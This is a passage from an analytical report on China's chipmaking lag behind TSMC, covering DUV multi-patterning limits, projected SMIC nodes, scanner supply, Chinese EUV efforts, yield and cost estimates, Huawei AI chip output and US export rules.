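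All of these estimates also use one company to represent a country. Tom's Hardware points out that TSMC is the only firm in Taiwan working on the most advanced nodes, and SMIC is the only one in China. UMC, Taiwan's second-largest foundry, doesn't appear to be moving beyond 14 nm. The article suggests that if TSMC and SMIC are excluded, the gap between the chip industries of Taiwan and China seems to be narrowing.

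## How missing tools slow the next node

Forecasts that SMIC will fall ten years or more behind TSMC assume that a fab without EUV machines will struggle to make each further node. DUV light limits how fine a pattern one exposure can print. SMIC can get past that limit with multi-patterning and keep shrinking its circuits, but each node takes more steps than the last and leaves less room for error.

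### The limit of one exposure

A scanner's lens focuses the pattern on a mask onto photoresist, a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. The closest spacing of lines the scanner can print is:

smallest pitch = 2 × k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. It can't exceed 1 in air, but the water in an immersion scanner raises it to 1.35. The factor k1 covers everything else, such as the photoresist and the angle of the lighting, and it can't go below 0.25 for a regular row of lines.

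That floor comes from the way a fine pattern scatters light. Parallel lines on a mask split the light into separate beams, and finer lines send the beams further apart. The lens has to catch at least two of them, because it is the interference between beams that recreates the lines on the wafer. Neighbouring beams are separated by wavelength ÷ pitch (measured in sines of angles), and the lens accepts a total spread of twice its numerical aperture. The finest pitch is therefore wavelength ÷ (2 × numerical aperture), which is the formula with k1 at 0.25:

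193 ÷ (2 × 1.35) = 71.5 nm

Fabs need some margin, so in practice they stop near a pitch of 80 nm, where k1 is about 0.28. Ahmad and Wagner measured pitches of 80 to 82 nm in wiring layers M4 to M6 of SMIC's N+3 process, which puts those layers at this limit. They note that leading-edge processes generally set such layers at the limit of a single DUV exposure.

Most EUV machines have a smaller numerical aperture than DUV machines, 0.33, but their 13.5 nm wavelength lowers the theoretical minimum pitch to about 20 nm. One EUV exposure can therefore print wires at N+3's tightest pitch, 32.5 nm, which is far below what one DUV exposure can print.

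### Double and quadruple patterning

The simplest way past the limit is to split a layer between two masks. The fab prints and etches every second line, then prints and etches the remaining lines in the gaps. But if the second exposure is 3 nm off to one side, the gap on that side of each new line becomes 3 nm narrower.

Self-aligned double patterning avoids this problem for regular rows of lines:

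1. The fab prints a row of temporary ridges, called mandrels, at a pitch the scanner can manage, such as 80 nm.
2. It deposits a thin film evenly over them.
3. It etches straight down until the film remains only on the sides of the mandrels. These thin strips are called spacers.
4. It removes the mandrels, which leaves two spacers for each one, at a pitch of 40 nm.
5. It etches the pattern of the spacers into the layer below, and uses further masks to cut the lines to length.

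Film thickness now sets the distance between lines, and fabs can control it more precisely than they can align two exposures. For self-aligned quadruple patterning, the fab uses the first spacers as new mandrels and repeats steps 2 to 4, which halves the pitch again.

| Method | Smallest pitch in theory (nm) | Smallest pitch in practice (nm) |
|---|---|---|
| One DUV exposure | 71.5 | about 80 |
| Double patterning | 36 | about 40 |
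| Quadruple patterning | 18 | about 20 |

The lowest wiring layer on N+3, M0, has a pitch of 32.5 nm. Double patterning would require SMIC to print mandrels at a 65 nm pitch, which is below the theoretical limit for DUV. With quadruple patterning, the mandrels can be 130 nm apart, well above that limit. Ahmad and Wagner also found that wire widths vary between 21.5 and 24 nm in a repeating pattern, as expected from quadruple patterning, which forms neighbouring lines and gaps in different steps.

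The next two layers, M1 and M2, have pitches of 38 and 40 nm, which are consistent with double patterning but leave SMIC little margin. M2 needs mandrels at a pitch of 80 nm, the usual practical limit, and M1 needs them at 76 nm, where k1 is only 0.27. On TSMC's N6, the tightest wiring layers have pitches of about 40 nm, so double patterning is enough for every wiring layer.

Other chipmakers have also used quadruple patterning. The fins on TSMC's N6 are 33 or 34 nm apart, too close for double patterning with DUV, and Intel used quadruple patterning for wires 36 nm apart on its 10 nm process, which came out years late. SMIC uses it for fins too. Ahmad and Wagner compared the fins in N+3's processor cores with those in its memory and concluded that both came from mandrels 128 nm apart. Unlike TSMC on N6, SMIC also had to use quadruple patterning for wiring, where designers need lines of many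 different lengths.

### Masks, alignment and scanner time

Cutting the wires to length accounts for many of the extra masks. On a layer with a 40 nm pitch, cuts in neighbouring wires are 40 nm apart, too close for one DUV exposure. To be free to cut any wire at any point, a designer must divide the cuts between two masks, which keeps those on each mask at least 80 nm apart. At a 32.5 nm pitch, two masks would leave the cuts only 65 nm apart, so the layer needs three.

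Counting the mandrel mask, a double-patterned layer at 40 nm needs three exposures and M0 on N+3 needs four, while a layer that EUV can print directly needs one. These counts are rough because designers can restrict where cuts fall and fabs can make cuts partly self-aligning.

Each extra exposure takes more scanner time. ASML's current flagship immersion machines process 330 wafers an hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). At that speed, one scanner can complete a three-exposure layer on 110 wafers an hour and a four-exposure layer on about 82. Each spacer also requires a deposition step, at least two etching steps, cleaning and measurement, so quadruple patterning adds work for several other kinds of machine.

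The cuts must also be placed accurately. The M0 wires on N+3 have a 32.5 nm pitch, with gaps of about 10 nm between them. If the edge of a cut is aimed at the middle of a gap, it can be off by only about 5 nm before the cut damages the next wire or leaves part of the intended one uncut. Scanners that meet the old Dutch threshold have an alignment error of 1.5 nm or less. But if two exposures are each misaligned with an earlier layer by 1.5 nm, they will typically be misaligned with each other by about 2.1 nm (1.5 × √2), assuming the errors are independent.

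Errors in the size of the cuts and the position of the spacers use up more of the 5 nm. If the mandrels are slightly too wide, for example, the gaps between the finished lines alternate between wide and narrow. Quadruple patterning keeps that error and adds any error in the second film.

### Density from layout

SMIC also made its cells smaller with three layout techniques: fewer fins, gate contacts above the active part of the transistor, and single diffusion breaks.

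Removing a fin from each of the two transistors in a cell's height shortens the cell by up to two fin pitches. On N+3 that is about 64 nm, or more than a fifth of the height of a three-fin cell. Transistors with fewer fins carry less current, but SMIC seems to have recovered some of the loss by making the fins taller and thinner. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that the fins are about 9.5 times as tall as they are wide, compared with 7.8 times on N6. Such fins carry more current for their width, but they break more easily and are harder to make uniform.

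The second technique places the contact that connects the gate to the wiring directly above the fins. In older layouts, the gate extends past the fins and the contact lands on the extension, over insulating material. The newer layout saves the space used by the extension, but it puts the gate contact between the contacts for the transistor's two ends, where a slight misalignment can cause a short circuit. Fabs prevent this by covering neighbouring structures with different insulators, so that an etch can remove one and leave the other intact.

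Single diffusion breaks narrow the cells, but the smaller gap between cells makes a transistor's behaviour depend more on what is next to it. SMIC has to measure these effects and include them in the software models that chip designers use.

SMIC also fits three M1 wires into the width of two gate pitches (3 × 38 nm = 2 × 57 nm), while N6 has one M1 wire per gate. The extra wires make it easier to connect a crowded cell, but they are why M1 is so close to the limit of double patterning.

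None of these techniques depends on the wavelength of light, so export controls on scanners don't directly block them. But SMIC can't repeat most of the savings. Going from two fins per transistor to one would cut a cell's current by about half, and a single diffusion break has no second gate to remove. TSMC's older N6 process already has two-fin cells and single breaks, so those two changes brought SMIC level with it.

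### Projections for N+4 and N+5

Ahmad and Wagner projected two further SMIC processes from the N+3 dimensions. Both are theoretical, and SMIC has published no plan for either.

| Process | Gate pitch (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Bohr density (million per mm²) | Gain over previous process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N+3 (measured) | 57 | 228 | 113.4 | 22% |
| N+4 (projected) | 54 | 198 | 137.8 | 22% |
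| N+5 (projected) | 53 | 170 | 163.6 | 19% |

N+4 would have almost exactly the density of TSMC's N5. To reach a cell height of 198 nm, SMIC would have to go back from five M0 wires per cell to four, which leaves fewer paths for connections. It would also have to halve the insulating space between the two types of transistor in each cell, as Intel did on its Intel 4 process and TSMC on its N3 family.

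The wiring above would have to shrink with the cell. Keeping the same number of M2 wires means a pitch of about 35 nm. Double patterning would then need mandrels at a 70 nm pitch, just below the theoretical limit, so M2 would require quadruple patterning. M1 would shrink to a 36 nm pitch if SMIC kept three wires for every two gates, and would probably need quadruple patterning too. SMIC could avoid that by relaxing the M1 pitch to 54 nm, with one wire per gate, but this would make the cells harder to connect.

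The 54 nm gate pitch looks easier, since Intel reached about the same pitch without EUV. Ahmad and Wagner think each step is plausible on its own, but that combining them would be harder than the move from N+2 to N+3 and would probably take longer. That move took 27 months, measured by phone launches. Another 27 months would put N+4 in a phone in February 2028, almost eight years after TSMC began volume production of N5. If Ahmad and Wagner are right about the difficulty, the lag at that density will be longer.

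N+5 would instead require SMIC to move the power wiring and some transistor contacts to the back of the chip, which would free space on the front and allow a cell height of 170 nm. The front wires could even be spaced slightly wider, with M0 at about 34 nm. But SMIC would have to thin the wafer, locate the transistors from behind, and form contacts and wires there without damaging the front. Even then, N+5 would be 24% less dense than TSMC's N3E.

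*A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, which AI Futures Project wrote with the publication The Substrate, takes a stricter view than Ahmad and Wagner. It puts the limit of DUV at 7 nm and argues that China can't "effectively" pursue more advanced nodes without EUV. Quadruple patterning can reach pitches of about 20 nm, so the optics don't impose that limit. If "effectively" means at a competitive cost, the two positions are compatible, because Ahmad and Wagner also expect N+5 to be much more expensive than processes of similar density elsewhere.

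### Imported scanners and their upkeep

All the advanced chips China makes today depend on imported scanners. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes China's 7 nm chips to DUV scanners that firms stockpiled from ASML before the restrictions took effect. The chips also depend on other imported equipment. TechRadar reports that SMIC still uses machines it acquired before October 2022 from two American suppliers, Applied Materials and Lam Research.

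The number of DUV scanners in China is uncertain. AI Futures Project counts about 180 imported from 2021 to 2024. IO+ reports that more than 300 are now thought to be running in Chinese fabs, after purchases of more than $13 billion between 2024 and early 2026. That sum would buy about 145 immersion scanners at nearly $90 million each. Purchases since 2024 and machines from before 2021 could therefore explain much of the difference, although the sources may also define DUV machines differently.

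A national total of advanced DUV machines overstates what SMIC can use, because many of them went to memory makers. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* found Chinese companies "aggressively acquiring" this equipment, which the rules barred only particular firms from buying. The memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

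The number of scanners matters more for how many chips SMIC can make than for whether it can develop a new node, which takes far fewer machines. But moving to a new node also affects output. By the rough count above, moving M1 and M2 to quadruple patterning would add one exposure to each layer, so SMIC would complete fewer wafers on N+4 than on N+3 with the same number of scanners.

Scanners also need regular maintenance, which ASML still provides in China but would have to stop under the MATCH Act. IO+ estimates that yields would degrade 12 to 18 months after losing ASML's support, but cites no test or past case. Yields would probably fall first on a fab's most advanced processes, because a scanner whose alignment has drifted by a nanometre or two may still be accurate enough for 28 nm chips but not for cuts with a 5 nm margin.

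Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese fabs have been preparing for a ban by hiring third-party engineers and using grey-market parts to keep older ASML machines running. The Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November 2026, so a ban would probably depend on whether Washington could enforce it over Dutch objections.

### Chinese-made tools

Chinese toolmakers have advanced furthest in etching and thin-film deposition machines, which multi-patterning uses more of. Domestic equipment made up 35% of Chinese fabs' purchases in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier, according to industry association figures cited by Tom's Hardware. The share was above 40% for both etching and deposition, the two steps that form spacers, compared with 25% for measuring equipment and 18% for lithography.

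These shares count purchases for all kinds of chips, so they don't show that a Chinese etcher can form the M0 layer of N+3. They are also partly a result of policy, because fabs adding capacity have had to buy at least half their equipment from domestic suppliers since the end of 2025. In March 2026, one of SMIC's founders and the heads of three other Chinese chip companies still called the country's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak".

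Lithography is the weakest part of China's chip toolmaking. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), the older of the country's two main lithography firms, ships no scanner more advanced than a 90 nm machine without immersion. It announced an immersion scanner for 28 nm chips in 2023, but no fab has put one into use.

A newer effort has gone further, and in September 2025 SMIC began testing an immersion scanner from Yuliangsheng, a start-up linked to Huawei. SMIC aims to use it on production lines from 2027. The Financial Times compared the scanner's design to ASML's NXT:1950i, which dates from 2008 or 2009. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a later Financial Times report that the machine uses lenses from Zeiss, the German company that makes ASML's optics. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. If the report is right, building many more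 of these scanners will require either a hidden source of lenses or a Chinese replacement.

In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed Shanghai company had begun making immersion scanners. Reuters' source identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, which has taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*. The company plans about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with SMIC among the first customers.

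"Mass production" overstates Aishengna's output of five scanners, which still need testing. ASML delivers about 130 immersion scanners in a typical year. Aishengna has not published its scanner's speed or alignment error, the two figures needed to judge whether SMIC could use it for multi-patterning. Tom's Hardware reports that many important parts come from Japan and that supply delays have limited output to five, so further export controls could affect these machines too.

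Forecasts for Chinese DUV machines differ partly because they are about different events. TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports an estimate by the Swiss bank UBS that would put high-volume production between 2028 and 2031. AI Futures Project expects domestic machines capable of 7 nm to enter large-scale commercial use in the mid-2030s.

One of its two methods matches the Yuliangsheng prototype to ASML's machines of 2007. From that year, ASML took eight years to sell a scanner capable of 7 nm, and TSMC took eleven to begin 7 nm production. Adding those periods to 2025 gives 2033 for the scanner and 2036 for production. The other method, which compares how the two industries developed from their beginnings, gives 2032 to 2038.

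The method relies on a single company's history, a weakness AI Futures Project acknowledges. ASML's eleven years also depended on when its customers wanted 7 nm chips, not just on how long the engineering took. SMIC already has a 7 nm-class process and could test a Chinese scanner on it immediately. But ASML could draw on experienced suppliers, while Chinese firms make less than 1% of the photoresist used for the main types of DUV lithography in China. A date between the two forecasts seems reasonable, and the UBS dates seem more plausible for the machines than for 7 nm chips made on them in quantity.

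A successful Chinese DUV scanner would let SMIC add or replace machines without buying from ASML, and so keep producing the nodes that DUV can reach. It wouldn't raise the limit on density, because it would use the same 193 nm light.

### EUV light sources and EUV machines

Only EUV would remove the need for most of this multi-patterning. China's most advanced known effort to build an EUV machine is a prototype in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen, which Reuters revealed in December 2025. Jacobs summarises the report in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. The team, which includes former ASML engineers, finished the prototype in early 2025, partly with components from older ASML equipment. It fills almost an entire factory floor and produces EUV light, but had made no working chips when Reuters reported on it. As of August 2026, it had not exposed a wafer, according to Tom's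 Hardware.

The project's official target is working chips by 2028, though people close to it consider 2030 more realistic. ASML's Fouquet said in 2025 that China would need "many, many years" to reach the point it has already reached, so outsiders can underestimate this work as well as exaggerate it.

Other Chinese groups are developing only the light source. Most fire a laser at tiny drops of tin to make a plasma that gives off EUV light. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* describes a light source from the start-up Langdao Silex, and iXBT's *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026), a Russian news report, describes another from EUVIC Optics.

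| Developer | Reported performance | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| Lin Nan's team | converts 3.42% of laser energy to EUV; commercial use needs about 5.5% | experimental source |
| Harbin Institute of Technology | about 100 W; ASML's production sources deliver about 600 W | experimental source |
| Langdao Silex | more than 15 W | prototype displayed unlit in autumn 2026; three to five years from commercial use |
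| EUVIC Optics | no power reported | prototype for inspecting chips and testing photoresist; raised about $7 million in November 2026 |

The power figures are hard to compare because Langdao Silex appears to measure its 15 W at the plasma, whereas ASML measures the light after a mirror has collected and focused it. Glass absorbs EUV, so the machine has to use mirrors, and each one loses about 30% of the light. After ten reflections, less than 3% remains. A weak source may be enough for experiments, but each wafer would take so long to expose that a fab couldn't produce chips economically.

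A production machine also needs mirrors accurate enough to form the image, a stage that positions each wafer to within about a nanometre, and enough reliability to run almost continuously. The Changchun Institute of Optics, which leads China's work on mirrors, has passed EUV light through a working optical system, but its mirrors are still less accurate and consistent than those from Zeiss, according to one of Reuters' sources.

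ASML's history shows how long these steps can take. IO+'s *China's all or nothing race for chip independence* counts 18 years from ASML's first demonstration in 2001 to commercial machines in 2019. The same interval from the Shenzhen prototype would end in 2043. AI Futures Project instead compares the prototype to ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 or 2008, and estimates large-scale production of 5 nm chips in 2037 to 2039. UBS thinks China is unlikely to develop EUV machines within the next decade.

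These forecasts are consistent with the 2028 target, which is for a prototype to make some working chips. ASML's early machines also printed test chips many years before any customer used EUV in volume. Knowing which approaches succeeded should save Chinese engineers time, and the state can fund their work without expecting an early profit. But even if those advantages halved the AI Futures Project's 12 to 14 years, volume production would begin in 2031 or 2032.

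SMIC will almost certainly have to make its next node with DUV. At a press event in September 2026, Huawei's Richard Yu confirmed that China was developing EUV machines but still relied on DUV for advanced chips, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *华为余承东：中国正研发极紫外光刻设备* (2026). He gave no date for an EUV machine.

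## Yield, cost and output at a given node

Two fabs can run equally dense processes and still supply very different numbers of chips:

good chips per month = wafers per month × chips per wafer × yield

A denser process fits more chips of a given design on each wafer, but the generation gap does not measure yield or how many wafers a fab processes.

### Defects and chip size

A speck of dust or a break in a wire can ruin the chip it lands on. If such defects fall at random, the average number on each chip is its area times the defect density, and the chance that a chip has none is:

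yield = exp(−area × defect density)

The table applies this formula to a 140 mm² phone chip (about the size of Huawei's Kirin 9030) and a 600 mm² AI chip, using illustrative defect densities. A standard 300 mm wafer holds about 450 of the phone chips or 90 of the AI chips.

| Chip area | Defects per cm² | Yield | Good chips per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 mm² | 0.1 | 87% | 390 |
| 140 mm² | 0.5 | 50% | 223 |
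| 600 mm² | 0.1 | 55% | 50 |
| 600 mm² | 0.5 | 5% | 4 or 5 |

With five times as many defects, the fab loses 43% of its phone chips and 91% of its AI chips. A process can therefore be good enough for phone chips but nearly useless for large AI processors, and a teardown would show both chips to be at the same node.

The formula usually underestimates the yield of large chips because defects tend to cluster, so several often land on one chip and leave others with none. A common correction is yield = (1 + area × defect density ÷ α)^−α, where a smaller α means more clustering. With α at 2, the worst-case yield in the table rises from 5% to 16%.

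Designers can also plan for defects. Nvidia's H100 has 144 main processing blocks, but Nvidia sells it with 132 switched on, so it can still sell chips with a few faulty blocks. If a 600 mm² chip could survive any single defect, its yield in the worst case would be 20%. Splitting the design into two 300 mm² dies also helps, because each die would yield 22% and the manufacturer could discard the bad ones before joining the rest. Huawei's Ascend 910C, an AI processor, contains two dies, though each is already very large.

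Besides random defects, a misaligned layer can spoil a large part of a wafer, and SMIC has more layers to align because it uses multi-patterning.

### Reported yields and prices at SMIC

SMIC doesn't publish yields for its 7 nm-class processes. The Financial Times reported in February 2025, citing two people with knowledge of the matter, that the yield of Huawei's latest AI chips had risen to nearly 40%, from about 20% a year earlier.

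Chinese sources told Patel and colleagues in 2023 that N+2's yield was good. That report and these figures could both be right about the same process, because the 2023 report was about a 107 mm² phone chip, which is much smaller than an AI die. A 20% yield on a 600 mm² AI die implies 0.27 defects per cm², and at that density the phone chip would yield 75%.

A 40% yield on the AI die implies about 0.15 defects per cm², which would give a chip the size of the Kirin 9030 a yield of 81%. The conversion is rough. SMIC's actual defect density is higher if Huawei counts chips with some faulty cores as good, and lower if the 40% figure also reflects chips lost in packaging.

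Evidence on cost is older and even thinner. In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that SMIC charged 40% to 50% more than TSMC for 5 nm and 7 nm products, and that its yield was less than a third of TSMC's. The effect on each chip is:

cost per good chip = wafer price ÷ (chips per wafer × yield)

Suppose a SMIC wafer costs 45% more than a TSMC wafer and has 0.15 defects per cm², compared with 0.1 for TSMC. A good 600 mm² die from SMIC then costs about twice as much as one from TSMC, and a good 140 mm² die about 56% more. The higher wafer price may also reflect scarcity, because customers whom TSMC has to turn away have few other suppliers. But state support may let SMIC sell wafers for less than they cost to make.

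Ahmad and Wagner conclude that N+3 is less mature and more expensive than TSMC's N6. SMIC's extra patterning steps support that conclusion, but cross-sections can't show how large the difference is. A high cost also doesn't necessarily stop production, because Huawei can't buy the same chip from TSMC and may be willing to pay twice the price.

### Huawei's AI chips and SMIC's wafers

Figures for Huawei's AI chip output in 2025 differed by a factor of two. According to the Financial Times, Huawei planned to make 100,000 of its Ascend 910C processors and 300,000 of the older 910B. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Neither figure came with a published calculation.

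The best-known forecast for 2026 is given in computing power rather than number of chips. In *AI and the American Dream*, his testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) said Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 processors. Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, took the forecast from an October 2025 article by Georgia Adamson and three co-authors at the Institute for Progress, another think tank.

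Feith also reported that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. At that ratio, the forecast amounts to roughly 0.3 to 1.3 million Huawei processors. If each processor contains two 600 mm² dies and 40% of the dies work, each wafer provides enough working dies for 18 processors. Huawei would then need between 1,400 and 5,900 wafers a month.

Phone chips compete with AI processors for the same production lines. At 81% yield, SMIC gets about 360 Kirin-sized chips from a wafer, so 40 million phone chips a year would take about 9,200 wafers a month. That is more than the AI processors need even at the top of the range. The same wafer can supply 360 phones or 18 AI processors, so Huawei can change its AI output a great deal by shifting wafers between them, without any change at SMIC.

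The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that SMIC planned to double its 7 nm capacity in 2026. In November 2026, Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers*, which relays another Financial Times report, still described capacity constraints at SMIC, so demand seems to have grown at least as fast as capacity.

A rough calculation suggests that scanners alone don't explain the shortage. One of ASML's fastest immersion scanners, exposing 330 wafers an hour and running 80% of the time, makes about 190,000 exposures a month. If a 7 nm-class wafer needs 50 immersion exposures, a plausible number chosen for illustration, one scanner can support about 3,800 wafers a month. SMIC's older machines are slower and it has to redo some exposures, but even at half that rate, ten scanners could support about 19,000 wafers a month.

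If the forecasts of Huawei's output are about right, something else is probably limiting it. One possibility is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of fast memory that sit beside an AI processor. The United States restricted sales of HBM to China in December 2024, and Huawei can't finish its processors without enough of it, however many dies SMIC makes. Low output is therefore weak evidence that SMIC's yield is poor.

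### Hua Hong's licence for N+2 and N+3

A second Chinese company may soon join SMIC in making 7 nm-class chips. Ahmad and Wagner say, without giving a source, that the government-ordered licence for SMIC's N+2 and N+3 processes goes to HLMC, Hua Hong's advanced chipmaking arm.

If HLMC succeeds, China's output would rise but its generation gap would stay the same, because the best Chinese process would still be N+3. The licence should let HLMC skip much of the development work, but not all of the work of raising yield. Engineers have to find and remove the causes of defects on their own machines, and HLMC's machines may differ from SMIC's.

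Ahmad and Wagner expect two AI chip designers, Alibaba's T-Head and Cambricon, to gain in particular. They also argue that sanctions aimed at SMIC alone become less effective once other fabs know how to run its processes. American officials appear to have noticed the problem. According to Feith, Commerce has reportedly sent private letters restricting business with one Chinese fab he doesn't name. He considers the letters no substitute for adding fabs to the public Entity List, and says dozens of fabs reportedly make restricted chips for Huawei.

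### Dies made by TSMC

Using Huawei's output to measure SMIC's would also overstate it, because TSMC made some of the dies. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, says in a letter to Kessler, *Moolenaar* (2026), that Huawei obtained "millions" of Ascend logic dies from TSMC in 2023 and 2024 through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that he calls a front company. When the press first reported the matter in 2024, Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei.

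Two million such dies would be enough for a million two-die processors, near the top of the range for Huawei's output in 2026. At a 40% yield, SMIC would have to process about 55,000 wafers to make that many dies. Huawei can also store bare dies and package them later, so processors it sold in 2025 or 2026 may contain dies from 2023. An analyst who counted all of these processors as Chinese production would overstate SMIC's output. When the stock runs out, Huawei's sales could fall even as SMIC's output rises.

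The Bureau of Industry and Security responded with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, a rule published on 16 January 2025. Until then, a foundry could accept a customer's description of an ordinary-looking design. The rule made foundries and packaging companies presume that certain advanced logic chips were AI chips requiring a licence.

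They had three ways to overcome that presumption (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). One was to work for an "approved" or "authorized" designer. The other two were to have certain fabs or approved packaging companies vouch for the finished chip, for instance by confirming how many transistors it had.

Chinese designers couldn't become authorized. An authorized designer had to have its headquarters in Taiwan or a listed group of countries, and no parent company in China, according to *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. The designer also had to give the foundry information about its business, which the foundry passed to BIS. But a Chinese company could still use TSMC if a fab or packaging company vouched for its chip.

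The rule's force came into doubt in May 2025, when BIS announced that it would not enforce a separate AI chip rule, the AI Diffusion Rule. Moolenaar wrote in his letter that this left it unclear whether a foundry could skip the checks when sending bare dies to an unapproved designer outside China, the route he said Huawei had used. He also wrote that many companies already assumed the checks still applied, so the doubt may have had little practical effect, at least at the largest foundries.

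BIS tightened the system in November 2026 with its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule removed two of the ways to overcome the presumption for designers with a location or ultimate parent in China and some other countries. Their chips now generally need a licence unless BIS has approved or authorized the designer. The presumption covers logic chips at "16/14 nanometer" or below that meet transistor-count criteria, according to the text quoted in The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026).

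Within days, TSMC told staff to halt affected Chinese orders at 16 nm and below unless the customer had an American licence, according to two people cited in *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*, a Reuters report published by The Straits Times. Those customers can generally still use 28 nm and 40 nm processes if their chips need neither HBM nor advanced packaging. TSMC confirmed only that it would comply with the rule.

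According to the same report, some Chinese AI chip designers had access to TSMC's 7 nm process until the rule took effect on 19 November. The claim comes from a single source, and Reuters could not verify the arrangements. If it is true, part of China's supply of AI chips still depended on TSMC four years after the October 2022 controls.

Phone chips are also affected, including the processors TSMC makes for Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo. An industry insider told the Financial Times that Washington would probably license these processors after some delay, according to Asianet Newsable. The disruption also reached companies outside China. Holland & Knight notes that Israeli designers can't qualify as authorized and need full approval.

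Because of the rule, measurements need to count chips that Chinese companies design separately from chips that Chinese fabs make. Designers that lose access to TSMC will probably turn to SMIC or HLMC. SMIC's 7 nm-class output could then grow while China's total supply of AI chips shrinks, and neither change would affect the generation gap between SMIC and TSMC.

### Output compared with the generation gap

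The simplest way to include quantity is to count chips or wafers near the frontier. GAO did this when it cited a figure of 7% for the share of Chinese chips within a generation of the frontier. A finer method weights each node's wafers by transistor density. SMIC's 14 nm node has about 29 million transistors per mm² and its N+3 node has 113.4 million, so 10,000 wafers at 14 nm count as about 2,600 at N+3. An analyst can add up a company's production this way and multiply by yield if it is known.

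A total transistor count treats old and new chips as interchangeable, which is more reasonable for some uses than for others. Four 14 nm chips can hold as many transistors as one N+3 chip of the same size, but they would use far more power and wouldn't fit in a phone.

For AI, analysts usually add up computing power instead. The estimates in Feith's testimony come from three publications:

| Claim | Feith's source |
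|---|---|
| Nvidia's leading chips are 5 to 8 times as powerful as Huawei's best, and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027 | Chris McGuire, Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025 |
| Huawei's Ascend 950PR, new in 2026, still lags Nvidia's H100 of 2022 | Hannah Petrovic and Azeem Azhar, Exponential View, May 2026 |
| The United States will produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents in 2026 and Huawei 62,000 to 160,000 | Georgia Adamson and colleagues, Institute for Progress, October 2025 |

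By the last of these estimates, Huawei makes between 0.9% and 2.3% as much computing power as the United States, which Feith rounds to 1% to 2%. He was urging senators to tighten export controls, and the forecast was eight months old when he cited it. But even if Huawei made five times the upper estimate, it would reach only about 12% of the American figure.

The comparison is less useful for judging fabs. "U.S. production" here must mean chips that American companies design, because TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. The Chinese figure covers only Huawei, not other designers such as Cambricon. It may also include dies made by TSMC, in which case it overstates what Chinese fabs can do.

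Very little of the difference in computing power between the chips comes from the process node. Nvidia makes the B300 on a process in TSMC's N5 family, and N5 is only 1.5 times as dense as SMIC's N+2 and 1.2 times as dense as N+3. The rest of the five- to eightfold lead comes from factors such as larger total die area, higher power consumption, faster memory and better design. Nvidia's chips also support number formats with fewer bits, which allow more operations per second at lower precision. The measured lead is therefore much larger in a format that only Nvidia's chip supports than in one that both chips support.

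Density would also explain only part of the lead's forecast growth by 2027, even if SMIC didn't advance at all. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, moves to TSMC's N3 family, which has about 1.6 times the density of N5. But the lead is forecast to grow from between five and eight times to 17 times, an increase by a factor of two to three and a half.

American designers would have 43 to 111 times Huawei's total computing power, and each of their chips would be five to eight times as powerful. Dividing the first ratio by the second implies that they would have between 5 and 22 times as many chips in B300 terms. If the ratio of chip counts stayed the same until 2027 and McGuire's forecast were right, the gap in total computing power would still double or triple.

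The gap in a fab's output can also grow without any change in technology. For working transistors:

output ratio = density ratio × ratio of wafers × ratio of yields

The next table starts from the density ratio of 2.2 between TSMC's N2 and SMIC's N+3. The other figures are illustrative.

| | Starting point | Leader builds faster | Follower builds faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density ratio | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
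| Wafer ratio | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| Yield ratio | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Output ratio | 16.5 | 26.4 | 10.6 |

The generation gap is three nodes in every column, but the output ratio in the middle column is two and a half times the ratio in the right-hand column. SMIC's plan to double its capacity and HLMC's licence both lower the ratio towards the right-hand value, while TSMC's expansion raises it towards the middle one.

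None of these measures shows how much computing power Chinese companies can use, since those companies also import chips. Feith cites an estimate by Isabel Juniewicz of Epoch AI, a research institute, that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Her median estimate of about 660,000 would be a third of the country's AI computing power. Smuggling and licensing can therefore change a Chinese AI company's access to chips even if SMIC's node, yield and output stay the same.

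## Estimating the lag without the controls

The effect of the export controls on SMIC is the difference between two lags:

effect of the controls = actual lag − lag without the controls

Laboratories can measure SMIC's actual lag behind TSMC, but analysts have to estimate what the lag would be if governments had let SMIC buy any machine it wanted. They have to base this estimate on SMIC's earlier plans, its past record or the progress of other chipmakers.

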